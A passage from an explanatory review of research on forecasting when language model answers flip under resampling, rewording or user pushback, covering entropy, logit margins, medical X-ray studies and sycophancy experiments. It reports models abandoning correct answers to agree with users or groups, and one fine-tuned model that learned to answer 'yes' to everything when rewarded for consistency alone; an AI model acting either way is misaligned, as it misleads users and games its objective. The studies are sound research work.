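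Solutions reached an average of about ten different final answers after large rises and seven or eight after small ones (0.63 and 0.47 when divided by 16). Large rises therefore predicted more disagreement, but a great deal remained after small ones, probably because the rewritten text contained other points where solutions could diverge. Position could also explain part of the gap, since an early cut leaves more text in which solutions can diverge.

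*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports a less favorable result for entropy. The researchers took long solutions written by four models, cut them at up to 128 line breaks each, and sampled 16 completions from each cut to estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer from that point. They then compared several methods of choosing ten line breaks by how well the chosen breaks captured the rises and falls in this chance. Entropy did about as well as choosing blindly. In one solution to a competition problem, six of the ten line breaks selected using entropy fell in a stretch where every completion was already correct.

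These two results are compatible. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) finds that entropy is consistently high just after a paragraph break and close to zero at a typical position. Paragraph breaks made up 2% to 3% of positions but 18% to 35% of the most uncertain ones. Entropy can therefore distinguish the start of a step from the middle of one, which is roughly the contrast that Zhou and colleagues tested. It is much less able to distinguish between candidates when all of them are line breaks.

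A shift in the answer itself was a better signal. At each line break, *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* added a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and read the probabilities of the next token. It compared each set of probabilities with the previous one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and $\ln 2$, or 0.69, when they have nothing in common. Either this measure or a related one based on hidden states ranked first in each of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

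Another test measured disagreement in a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning. Two continuations from the same line break ended in different answers 55% of the time when the shift was in the top third, and 24% of the time when it was in the bottom third. But reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the shift did, raising agreement between pairs of continuations from about 5% to 63%.

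### Entropy over meanings

The other way to keep wording out of the measurement is to group sampled replies by meaning before computing the answer entropy. Researchers call the result *semantic entropy*. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and replies "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. The entropy is 1.28 nats if these are treated as four different strings. Grouping them by meaning gives a 90–10 split and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. If those shares are accurate, two further replies will disagree 18% of the time, as in the first example.

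Semantic entropy is computed from repeated samples, so it measures disagreement rather than forecasting it. A semantic entropy probe can forecast it from the hidden states of a single pass. To train one, researchers sample many replies to each training question, compute the question's semantic entropy, and train the probe to estimate that number. Because the probe is trained on a measure of disagreement, it predicts disagreement between samples more directly than token entropy does.

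Most of this research, though, has been about catching false statements. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, describe semantic entropy as a hallucination detector and list several successors to the 2024 work on semantic entropy and its probes. One replaces the strict grouping of replies with degrees of similarity between them. Another uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy from fewer samples. A third, semantic energy, uses logits and is meant for cases where semantic entropy fails. Semantic entropy would fail, for example, if a model repeated the same false answer in every sample, because the entropy would be zero.

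### Peak entropy and wrong answers

Chen and colleagues' own signal needs only one run. At each token they take the 50 most probable candidates, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy $H_t$. They also compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_t$ between these probabilities and those at the previous token. The signal is the highest value that the sum reaches anywhere in the text:

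$$S = \max_t\,(D_t + H_t)$$

They tested how well this number separates wrong answers from right ones, which is a different task from predicting disagreement. The models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining facts from several passages.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AUROC for errors | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC for errors |
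|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.4% | 0.673 | 48.3% | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.7% | 0.687 | 63.2% | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 0.692 | 70.4% | 0.675 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.1% | 0.714 | 41.0% | 0.568 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 0.643 | 53.7% | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 0.644 | 67.5% | 0.654 |

All twelve values are above chance, but none is high. Longer texts also have more chances to reach a high peak. When Chen and colleagues used only the first 50 tokens, the GSM8K values fell to between 0.565 and 0.654.

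Adding divergence, which measures the change between tokens, to entropy improved prediction very little. On 300 GSM8K questions, the combined signal had an AUROC of 0.657 for the smallest Llama model (95% confidence interval 0.553 to 0.756), compared with 0.650 for peak entropy alone and 0.511 for peak divergence alone. The difference of 0.007 between the combined signal and entropy alone is negligible given the width of that interval. The small gain is unsurprising because divergence can't exceed 0.69, while the entropy of 50 candidates can reach 3.9.

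The signal reversed on ReClor, a benchmark of multiple-choice logic questions, where the AUROC was 0.054. The model answered only 8 of 300 questions correctly in the required short format, and nearly all 8 had higher peaks than the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to stable errors. With so few correct answers, the exact AUROC is unreliable.

Chen and colleagues also found that solutions were more often correct when instability peaked early. Of 100 GSM8K solutions by the smallest Llama model, 57 had their peak in the first quarter of the text, and 26 of those were correct. Another 14 had their peak in the second half, and only 2 of those were correct. They call early instability corrective, because the model has time to settle on a sound approach, and late instability destructive.

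"Corrective" seems too generous a term for early peaks, since more than half of the solutions with them were still wrong. The comparison with late peaks also depends on 14 cases. But the pattern persisted in an analysis of only the first 50 tokens, where accuracy was 54% for peaks in the first quarter of that window and 28% for peaks in the second half. This makes it less likely that late peaks have lower accuracy merely because the text is about to end.

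### When all the samples agree

Answer entropy also doesn't detect Chen and colleagues' stable errors. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these errors in how a model ranks its own solutions. In their illustration, five solutions all reach the same wrong answer, 20, so the answer entropy is zero. But when the model compares the solutions in repeated trials, one of them moves from first place to last.

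They sample five solutions per question and have the same model judge which of two is better. Each trial uses four randomly chosen pairs, just enough to link all five solutions. A statistical model then fills in the remaining comparisons and converts them into a ranking distribution $\pi^{(m)}$, which assigns each solution a share of the total preference. After five trials, the instability between trials is

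$$U_{\text{across}} = H[\bar\pi] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[\pi^{(m)}]$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average of the $M$ rankings. This is zero if every trial gives the same ranking and grows as the rankings diverge.

Some of that divergence comes from comparing different pairs in each trial, so Chaudhury and colleagues replaced the model's judgments with random ones as a control. On synthetic arithmetic problems, this lowered the average AUROC of across-trial instability from 0.806 to 0.568, which indicates that most of the predictive information came from the model's judgments.

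The predicted outcome mixes error with disagreement. A question counts as unreliable if at least one of its five answers is wrong. If a question has only one correct answer and two of its five answers disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the question is unreliable by definition. This gives answer entropy a large built-in advantage, and on one set of competition problems its AUROC is 1.00 for all five models.

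Answer entropy can miss an unreliable question only when all five answers are the same wrong answer. Such questions tie with the reliable ones at zero entropy, and AUROC counts each tie as half. If they make up a share $u$ of the unreliable questions, the AUROC is therefore $1 - u/2$. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.816. That would make $u$ about 37%, or somewhat less if correct answers written in different formats sometimes counted as disagreement.

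Adding across-trial instability raised the AUROC to 0.843, recovering only a small part of what answer entropy missed. For the other four models, the AUROC rose by 0.024 to 0.036 on the same benchmark. Each question required 20 comparisons in addition to the five solutions.

On HotpotQA, the method made results worse for the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nearly equal preference to all five solutions whether they were right or wrong, perhaps because short factual answers leave little reasoning to compare. Chaudhury and colleagues also measured how well each signal ranked questions by reliability, so that the least reliable could be set aside. Claude's score fell from 0.839 with answer entropy alone to 0.742 with the combined signal.

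## Can one reading of the model show which answers will change when a question is reworded?

The effect of rewording is harder to predict than the effect of resampling, because the model computes new logits for each wording. The margin on the original wording shows only how far the answer is from flipping.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested how well that distance alone predicts whether rewording a question will change the answer. They used MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, after fine-tuning five of its 34 layers. For each of 861 yes/no questions about chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, they read the logits for "Yes" and "No" at the first token of the reply and computed the entropy. They then asked the same question in about five other wordings and counted a flip if any of them changed the answer.

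Of the 861 answers, 114 flipped. Entropy on the original wording predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.823 (95% confidence interval 0.778 to 0.864). Five copies of the model, fine-tuned with different random seeds, averaged 0.828. On 196 questions about X-rays from a Boston hospital, the AUROC was 0.821. A second fine-tuned model, LLaVA-RAD-7B, reached 0.83 on the Spanish X-rays and 0.905 on the Boston ones.

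Values above 0.5 are expected, since entropy ranks two-option answers exactly as the margin does. The study adds a measure of how strong the link is. If the most damaging rewording moved every margin by exactly 2 toward the other answer, every answer with a margin below 2 would flip, every other answer would hold, and the AUROC would be 1. An AUROC of 0.82 therefore implies that the size of the shift varies a good deal from question to question. In about 18% of pairs made up of one answer that flipped and one that held, the answer that flipped had the lower entropy. After Sadanandan and Behzadan set aside the most uncertain fifth of the answers, 5.7% of the rest still flipped.

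Some of those confident flips could be reasonable, because a rewording can slightly change a question's meaning. Leaving out the rewordings that reverse the question barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.826 without them. But a language model wrote the rewordings, and only 28 of the 861 questions have a rewording that a clinician reviewed individually.

All of these figures describe fine-tuned models. With fine-tuning, MedGemma-4B flipped on 13% of questions instead of 74%, and its accuracy rose from 79% to 91%. A companion paper suggests that fine-tuning does this by making the margin move less when the wording changes. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found that similar training reduced the average movement on 158 questions from 1.63 to 0.33 logits and the flip rate from 14.6% to 4.4%. Nagisettygari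 and Sindiramutty, by contrast, reduced rounding flips by making near-ties rarer. When Sadanandan and Behzadan rewarded consistency alone, the model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which made its consistent answers useless.

### Larger models and other kinds of question

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with six published rewrites, and kept those that the model answered correctly in their original form. They defined the margin as the gap between the correct option and the strongest wrong one. Because the model had chosen the correct option, this is the same as the gap between its top two options, which can be computed without the answer key.

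About 8% of the rewrites made Qwen's answer wrong, and about 7% made Gemma's wrong. The original margin alone predicted which rewrites would cause these errors, with an AUROC of 0.869 for Qwen and 0.787 for Gemma. Qwen's margin was a better predictor on rewrites of ReClor's logic questions, though only 15 answers changed.

| Study | Model | Test cases | AUROC of the original reading |
|---|---|---|---|
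| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned | 861 Spanish X-ray questions | 0.823 |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned | 196 Boston X-ray questions | 0.821 |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | LLaVA-RAD-7B, fine-tuned | 732 Spanish X-ray questions | 0.83 |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | LLaVA-RAD-7B, fine-tuned | 167 Boston X-ray questions | 0.905 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 2,394 rewrites of MMLU questions | 0.869 |
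| Hu and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | 2,568 rewrites of MMLU questions | 0.787 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 604 rewrites of ReClor questions | 0.956 |

The two studies count flips differently. Sadanandan and Behzadan count a flip when any of several rewordings changes an answer in either direction, while Hu and colleagues score each rewrite separately and count only changes from right to wrong. The MMLU rewrites also vary in quality. In an AI-assisted check of 100 questions, three of the six types of rewrite failed every time because they might have changed the task.

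There are few direct tests like these, and all use questions with a fixed list of options. For open-ended answers, there seems to be no published test of whether entropy or margin on one wording predicts a flip under another. Sadanandan and Behzadan leave free text to future work and note that it would need semantic entropy. The models in the table are also much weaker than today's leading systems.

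Some related research comes close to predicting flips. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) sets the task of predicting whether a model will answer a particular variation of a prompt well, rather than whether its answer will change. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) finds that uncertainty on a medical question carries some information about which answers will fail once the correct option is removed. These failures aren't flips either, because removing the option changes the task.

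With more than two options, the choice between margin and entropy also matters. *Precision on Demand* (2026) compared the tokens that one small model preferred at high and low numerical precision, which differed at 3.8% of 36,724 positions. A small margin predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.959, against 0.928 for entropy. Whether the margin has the same advantage when a question is reworded is an open question.

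### A confident answer that flipped

In the X-ray research, one answer flipped when the question was reworded, even though its large margin and low entropy had suggested it was stable. Before fine-tuning, MedGemma-4B answered "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) with a margin of 8.75, a probability of 99.98%, and an entropy of about 0.002 nats. When the question was "Is pleural fluid present?", it answered "no" with a margin of 0.625.

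The case comes from FlipBank, a set of 158 flips that Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) describe in *PSF-Med*. The two wordings had to be very similar by an automatic measure, and each reply had to be a clear "yes" or "no". They call these flips "high-confidence", which refers to their own confidence that each flip was real, not the model's confidence in its answers, so FlipBank may well include near-ties.

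They used a sparse autoencoder to find out what moved the margin. This second network approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few active "features" from a list of 16,384. Each feature adds a fixed direction to the hidden state when it is active. Between the two pleural questions, feature 3818 at layer 17 rose from 0 to 268. Across FlipBank, the change in this feature correlated with the shift in the margin at 0.71.

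Correlation doesn't show whether the feature causes the shift, so Sadanandan and Behzadan removed the feature's change from the hidden state of the reworded question and ran the rest of the model. This undid 45% of the shift in the margin on average and restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. In the pleural case, the margin went from −0.625 to 2.0, which is 28% of the way back but enough to restore the "yes". Switching the feature off for every question also lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%. The feature is evidently one cause of flips, but in most FlipBank cases the rest of the shift was enough to change the answer.

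It is less clear what the feature responds to, because two papers describe it differently. *PSF-Med* concludes that it responds to formal clinical wording, which makes the model more reluctant to report a finding. The feature's activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" The companion paper by Sadanandan and Behzadan concludes that the feature separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out, and explicitly rejects a simple split between formal and casual wording.

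The two papers even report different scores for questions of the form "Does this show X?", between 0 and 50 in one and 296 in the other. Neither explanation fits the pleural case, where both questions are fairly formal and ask whether a finding is present. The patching results don't depend on what the feature is called, but calling it "the formality feature" would be too confident.

Changing how a question is written can also activate a component that overrides information the model already has. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models to count a word that appeared ten times in a list. Three gave the wrong number when spaces separated the words, although a probe could read the correct count from their hidden states. A block late in the network replaced that count with a fixed wrong number. Using commas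 instead of spaces corrected the answer in two of the three models.

### The size and direction of the internal change

A reworded question can change the hidden state a lot without changing the answer. Because the margin is the dot product of the last hidden state with $g$, the difference between the two competing tokens' vectors, a rewording that moves that state by $\delta$ changes the margin by

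$$\Delta = g \cdot \delta = \lVert g \rVert\,\lVert \delta \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $\delta$. A movement at right angles to $g$ leaves the margin where it was, however large the movement is. A much smaller one that points against $g$ can flip the answer.

Hu and colleagues examined the size and direction of the hidden state's movement separately. Size helped somewhat in telling harmful rewrites from harmless ones. For 92 questions, some rewrites broke Qwen's answer and others didn't, which gave 625 pairs of a harmful and a harmless rewrite of the same question. In 68% of the pairs, the harmful rewrite moved the hidden state further at layer 52 of 64. In 78%, the movement it caused grew by a larger factor over the next two layers.

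Adding both measurements to the original margin raised the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.953 for Qwen, and similar measurements raised it from 0.787 to 0.910 for Gemma. But the model has to process the reworded question through most of its layers to produce these higher values, so they are not forecasts from one reading. By then it would be simpler to let the model finish and read the new answer. Hu and colleagues also chose the layers using the same MMLU data. On ReClor, the finished formula did worse for Qwen than the original margin alone, 0.926 against 0.956.

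To test the effect of direction, they edited Qwen's hidden state at layer 54 on 44 questions, each with a harmful and a harmless rewrite. They split the movement caused by a rewrite into two parts, one along the movement's direction at layer 52 and one at right angles to it. They then gave the second part the direction it had under the other rewrite, keeping the size of both parts fixed.

Swapping in the direction from the harmless rewrite corrected 33 of the 44 wrong answers (75%). Random directions also corrected about 39% of them, perhaps because any edit that removes the harmful direction helps. The reverse swap is more convincing, because the harmful direction broke 15 of the 44 right answers (34%) while random directions broke about 1%. Two internal changes of the same size can therefore have opposite effects on the answer.

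Hu and colleagues found no single direction that was harmful for every question, which makes forecasting harder. The effect of a rewrite depended even on the order of the answer options. They tested the ReClor rewrites with the options in four orders, using only questions that Qwen answered correctly in all four before rewriting. Of the 32 rewrites that made Qwen answer incorrectly in at least one order, 28 did so in exactly one, and none did so in all four. A reading taken on the original question can measure the margin, but it's hard to see how it could predict a push that depends so closely on the exact text of the reworded question.

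### How common these flips are

*PSF-Med* is also the largest study of how often rewording a question about a medical image changes a model's answer. It includes 92,856 rewordings of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested nine models, and the share of rewordings that changed the answer ranged from 3.3% for a fine-tuned MedGemma to 36.8% for RadFM.

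Such rates depend heavily on whether they count rewordings or questions. On the Spanish X-rays, 13.1% of rewordings changed MedGemma-4B's answer, but 42.4% of questions had at least one rewording that did. These figures are compatible, because if each of four rewordings had an independent 13.1% chance of flipping the answer, $1 - 0.869^4$, or 43%, of questions would have at least one flip.

The flip rate also depends on the choice of questions. SAIL Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, now keeps a leaderboard restricted to yes/no questions. On these, MedGemma-27B flips on an average of 9.5% of rewordings across the three countries, compared with 13.6% in the paper.

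How often answers change also depends heavily on the kind of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6% to 8% of answers. Changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" or a similar phrase changed 25% to 35%. An automatic measure of how similar the two wordings were barely correlated with flipping (−0.09).

A low flip rate is not always good, because a model can keep its answers steady by ignoring the image. This may partly explain why MedGemma-27B flipped about half as often as MedGemma-4B on one set of questions. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank gray image, the larger model kept the same answer on 85% of questions and the smaller one on 66%. The link between flipping less and ignoring the image is loose, since a third model, CheXagent, flipped most often of all and still kept 71% of its answers with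 the blank image.

Flips are also common outside medicine. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's results differed between wordings on 21% of TruthfulQA questions, 15% of GSM8K problems and 8% of problems in MATH-500, a harder set. Larger models generally flipped less often. On GSM8K, the rate fell from 48% for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 16% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Models also flipped less often when they were allowed to reason at length before answering.

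These rates compare grades such as "correct" and "incorrect", so two different wrong answers count as agreement. The smallest Qwen3 model answered none of the difficult factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, which explains why its grades conflicted on only 8% of them, compared with 35% for the largest model.

Rewording multiple-choice questions also moves answers in both directions. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that when a Spanish test was reworded, 126 answers went from wrong to right and 124 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The English version had 102 gains and 149 losses. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found a larger drop, with two 7-billion-parameter models losing 6 to 10 points of accuracy on reworded science questions.

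### Asking in several wordings

Anyone who can run the model several times doesn't have to rely on one reading. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared sampling six answers to one wording of a question with sampling one answer to each of six wordings. They turned the answers into vectors and used the spread of those vectors to predict whether the model was wrong.

Using six wordings raised GPT-3.5's AUROC for errors from 0.790 to 0.849 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 0.668 to 0.696 on Natural Questions, which is harder for the model. On TriviaQA, sampling four wordings three times each gave 0.874, compared with 0.835 for sampling one wording twelve times.

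The spread splits into two parts. If $Y$ is the answer vector and $\theta$ the wording, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big)$$

where each variance is summed over the entries of the vector. The first term is the disagreement among answers to the same wording, and the second is the difference between the average answers to different wordings. A large second term means that the model is sensitive to phrasing. It won't be zero even for a model that ignores phrasing, because averages of a few samples differ by chance. With $n$ samples per wording, chance alone makes the second term about $1/n$ of the total.

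Cox and colleagues used this to compare the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after it was trained as a chat assistant. With six samples from each of two wordings, chance would account for 17% of the spread on TriviaQA. The measured share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model. Extra wordings raised the error-detection score only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model, but from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat model. Chat training may therefore have made the uncertainty on any single wording less representative, though the evidence comes from one pair of models from 2023.

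These tests are about predicting errors, and when answers to the six wordings disagree, a flip has already happened. Cox and colleagues did not check whether the answers to the first six wordings predict a change on a seventh, which would be a closer test of forecasting.

Faghih and colleagues tried a variant that takes less compute, in which the model rewords the question itself and then answers once. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised GPT-3.5's share of correct answers from 9.2% to 12.3%. But its share of wrong answers also rose, from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined to answer far less often.

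## Does low confidence predict that a model will give in to a user?

A model's confidence before a user objects can predict which answers will change, but only if the user doesn't push harder against answers the model is more confident in. The simplest test is to compare how often the model gives in on questions it answers the same way every time and on questions where its answers vary.

Guo and colleagues ran this test on seven models. For each question, they sampled the model's answers over ten options and computed their entropy. They then had the model choose among four of those options and suggested a fifth, wrong one. They worded the suggestion mildly, asking the model to consider the new option, re-evaluate the question and decide between that option and its first choice.

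For two of the four question sets, the table shows how often the models switched answers. A question is "unanimous" if every draw gave the same answer (zero entropy) and "split" otherwise.

| Model | Economics, unanimous | Economics, split | Business, unanimous | Business, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 13.5% | 40.9% | 22.8% | 33.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 29.1% | 14.1% | 17.4% |
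| Granite 4.1 30B | 7.4% | 21.4% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.0% | 60.6% | 40.4% | 61.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6% | 12.4% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% | 77.2% | 10.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5% | 21.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Including the two medical sets, models switched more often on split questions than on unanimous ones in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Olmo 3.1 on business questions, where uncertainty made no difference. A few of the other differences were negligible. For example, GPT-5.4 switched on 18.1% of split diagnosis questions and 16.6% of unanimous ones, so uncertainty was almost useless for predicting its switches in diagnosis, although it was informative in economics.

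Flagging every split economics question would catch only about a third of Llama's switches, even though the model switched on 77% of split questions and 7% of unanimous ones. It switched on 9.9% of all economics questions, so about 4% of them must have been split. Out of every 1,000 questions, then, about 41 were split, and the model switched on 32 of those. It also switched on 67 of the 959 unanimous ones. As a two-level score, this flag has an AUROC of about 0.66.

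Guo and colleagues call switching on unanimous questions "pure sycophancy", meaning that the model agrees with the user because its training rewarded agreement. The label seems too strong, because a model can choose the same wrong option in all 100 draws from the ten-option version. There is a one-in-nine chance that the user suggests that option, and switching then returns the model to the answer it chose in every draw. There is a five-in-nine chance that the option doesn't appear at all, and the model then has to defend an answer it never chose in those draws.

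When Guo and colleagues suggested the wrong option that the model had chosen most often, switching increased even on unanimous questions, which fits this explanation. Attributing the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists also generally increased switching.

### Asking again without the objection

An undecided model may change its answer simply because someone asks again. To separate this from the effect of an objection, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used about 760,000 replayed conversations with eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contains a question, an answer, one line from the user and a request for a final answer. In the matched control, everything is identical except that the user's line is missing. The effect of the line is

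$$\Delta = r_{\text{line}} - r_{\text{control}}$$

where $r$ is the share of replays in which the final answer differs from the first. The control matters for some models more than others. On the longest of a set of arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers with no objection at all.

The main test used 240 short first-person stories, each of which the model had to judge morally wrong or acceptable. Outsiders can't read the hidden states of closed models, so Huang and Zhang estimated indecision by asking for a verdict on each story 21 times. If $\hat p$ is the share of draws that gave one of the two verdicts, the *boundary proximity* of the story is

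$$u = 1 - |2\hat p - 1|$$

Boundary proximity is 0 when every draw agrees and 1 when the draws split evenly. A 17–4 split gives 0.38. With only two possible verdicts, boundary proximity ranks stories in the same order as answer entropy.

Sampling requires no access to the model's internals, but it can't distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one. A model that gives the rarer verdict 13% of the time will still produce 21 identical draws about once in 20 attempts. With 100 draws, a verdict given 3% of the time is missed about as often. A logit margin could rank the unanimous cases, whereas sampling gives them all the same score. Asking the model how sure it is isn't equivalent to measuring the margin. Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that such ratings track the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the evidence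 for that answer.

User pushback had a much larger effect when the model was undecided. Huang and Zhang compared unanimous stories, where all 21 draws agreed, with those near the boundary, where at least 4 of the 21 disagreed with the majority. When the user said "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong" (or "acceptable" if the model had said "wrong"), the effect, averaged over ten models, was 39.7 points larger near the boundary than on unanimous stories. The effect of "I don't think your answer is right" was 36.5 points larger.

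The pattern held in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Claude Opus 5, did not change its verdict at any level of indecision. GPT-6 Astra, an eleventh model added later, changed its verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays. Low confidence cannot predict when a model will give in if the model almost never does.

### Many small effects

Stories near the boundary were rare. Between 175 and 223 of the 240 stories were unanimous, depending on the model. A small effect on many stories can produce as many flips as a large effect on few. For example, an objection that raises the chance of a flip by 5 percentage points on 200 stories causes ten extra flips, as many as one that raises it by 100 points on ten stories.

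For Claude Sonnet 5, for example, Huang and Zhang report the effect of the "fairly confident" line on unanimous stories, on the ten stories near the boundary, and overall. They also report that unanimous stories supplied 60.5% of the total. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| Stories | Number | Effect of the line | Extra flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 draws agree | about 212 | 17.5 points | 37 |
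| 1 to 3 draws disagree | about 18 | about 80 points | 15 |
| 4 or more draws disagree | 10 | 91.7 points | 9 |
| All stories | 240 | 25.5 points | 61 |

For this model, even one to three dissenting draws were a strong sign that the verdict would change. But 37 of the 61 extra flips came from stories with unanimous draws, so a warning based on any disagreement would miss them. Unanimous stories also accounted for 53% of the effect for GPT-5 mini and 60% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the other two models that responded most to this line.

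How far a model moves also depends on the wording of the user's reply, which can't be known from a measurement taken beforehand. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion but only 4.7 points when the user said the answer wasn't right. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 points in the first case and 21.7 in the second. Huang and Zhang ranked ten models by how far each kind of reply moved them, and the two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01.

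Some flips happen because the first answer was unusual for the model. Huang and Zhang also replayed verdicts that a model had given in only a minority of its draws. In nine of ten models, the user's opposing opinion increased switching by 32.5 to 76.8 points. The user was pushing the model back toward its usual verdict, so most of the effect has little to do with pleasing the user.

### When the margin protects an answer

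In open-weight models, researchers can measure both the margin and the push. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, did this for 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ranging from base models, which have only learned to continue text, to the assistants that companies released. They measured how far the model's own answer $\hat a$ was ahead of the option $x$ that the user would suggest:

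$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x)$$

The push is how much the suggestion reduces this gap. As with any other disturbance, the model can switch to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

Yao and colleagues sorted the questions that each model answered correctly into five equal groups, from the smallest gap to the largest. They then put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before each question, always naming a wrong option. The push from this sentence varied by at most a factor of two or three across the groups, while the gap grew several-fold. Whether a model flipped therefore depended mostly on the size of the gap, and flips became much rarer as the gap increased.

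A low flip rate may therefore mean only that a model starts with large gaps between its top two options. Training a base model into an assistant multiplied the typical gap by two to twenty, without generally weakening the push. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also found, across 56 open-weight models, that this training mainly increases the margin in favor of the correct answer.

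Large gaps offered less protection once the model had already answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the released models gave up more than half of their correct answers in the group with the smallest gaps. In the group with the largest gaps, they gave up 6% to 52%, depending on the model.

Results were worse when the user named an alternative answer. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of questions when it came before the question, but on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. OLMo-2 switched on every question with the largest margins, and the released Mistral and Llama-3.1 models switched on nearly all of them. If every answer flips, no signal can rank them by how likely they are to flip. Only the released Qwen2.5 model behaved as the margin would suggest, switching on nearly all questions with the smallest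 margins and about a quarter of those with the largest.

Yao and colleagues call the uniform switching compliance, because a model that weighed the user's opinion against its own should switch less often when it is confident. But the models they tested are fairly old and small and had to answer with a single letter. Lee's study showed that room for a longer reply can change how a model responds to a challenge. In three of Lee's four runs, combining a probe with confidence raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06, so hidden states may hold information that confidence lacks.

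### Confident answers that gave way to a group

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, measured confidence as a difference between probabilities. Their confidence margin is

$$M = P(\text{correct}) - P(\text{false})$$

where "false" is the particular wrong answer that the user or group will later promote. They measured it before any pressure, on 2,995 questions that were neither too hard nor too easy for the models. The pressure came either from one authoritative user or from three other agents who all agreed on the false answer, and each kind had a mild and an aggressive version.

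Under the aggressive consensus, Qwen2.5-7B complied more than 60% of the time even when its margin was close to 1. InternLM3-8B hardly ever complied above a margin of 0.6. Llama-3.1-8B was in between, and followed a single user about 20% of the time at a margin of 0.8. These figures are approximate, especially at the ends of the curves, because they come from smooth curves fitted to the data.

A margin large enough to withstand one kind of pressure may be too small for another. In Zhang and Chen's data, Qwen2.5-7B gave in less to one user than to a group, and in Yao and colleagues' conversations the same model kept about three quarters of its firmest answers. The 60% figure should therefore not be read as a finding about users.

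The probability scale also hides differences between confident answers. With two options, a logit lead of 5 gives a confidence margin of 0.987, and a lead of 10 gives 0.9999. Pressure that cut the lead by 7 logits would flip the first answer but not the second, although both margins look like 1 on most graphs.

Zhang and Chen then classified the outcomes with a linear rule based on two quantities, the correct answer's initial logit lead and the amount by which pressure raised the false answer's logit. The rule classified between 73% and 90% of cases correctly, depending on the model. They conclude that compliance is a deterministic competition between the two quantities. But much of this result is arithmetic, because the model picks whichever answer has the higher logit after the pressure. If the rule had also included how far the pressure lowered the correct answer's logit, it would have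 been almost perfect by definition. The rule also can't forecast compliance, because measuring the effect of the pressure requires applying it first.

### How much should the model have moved?

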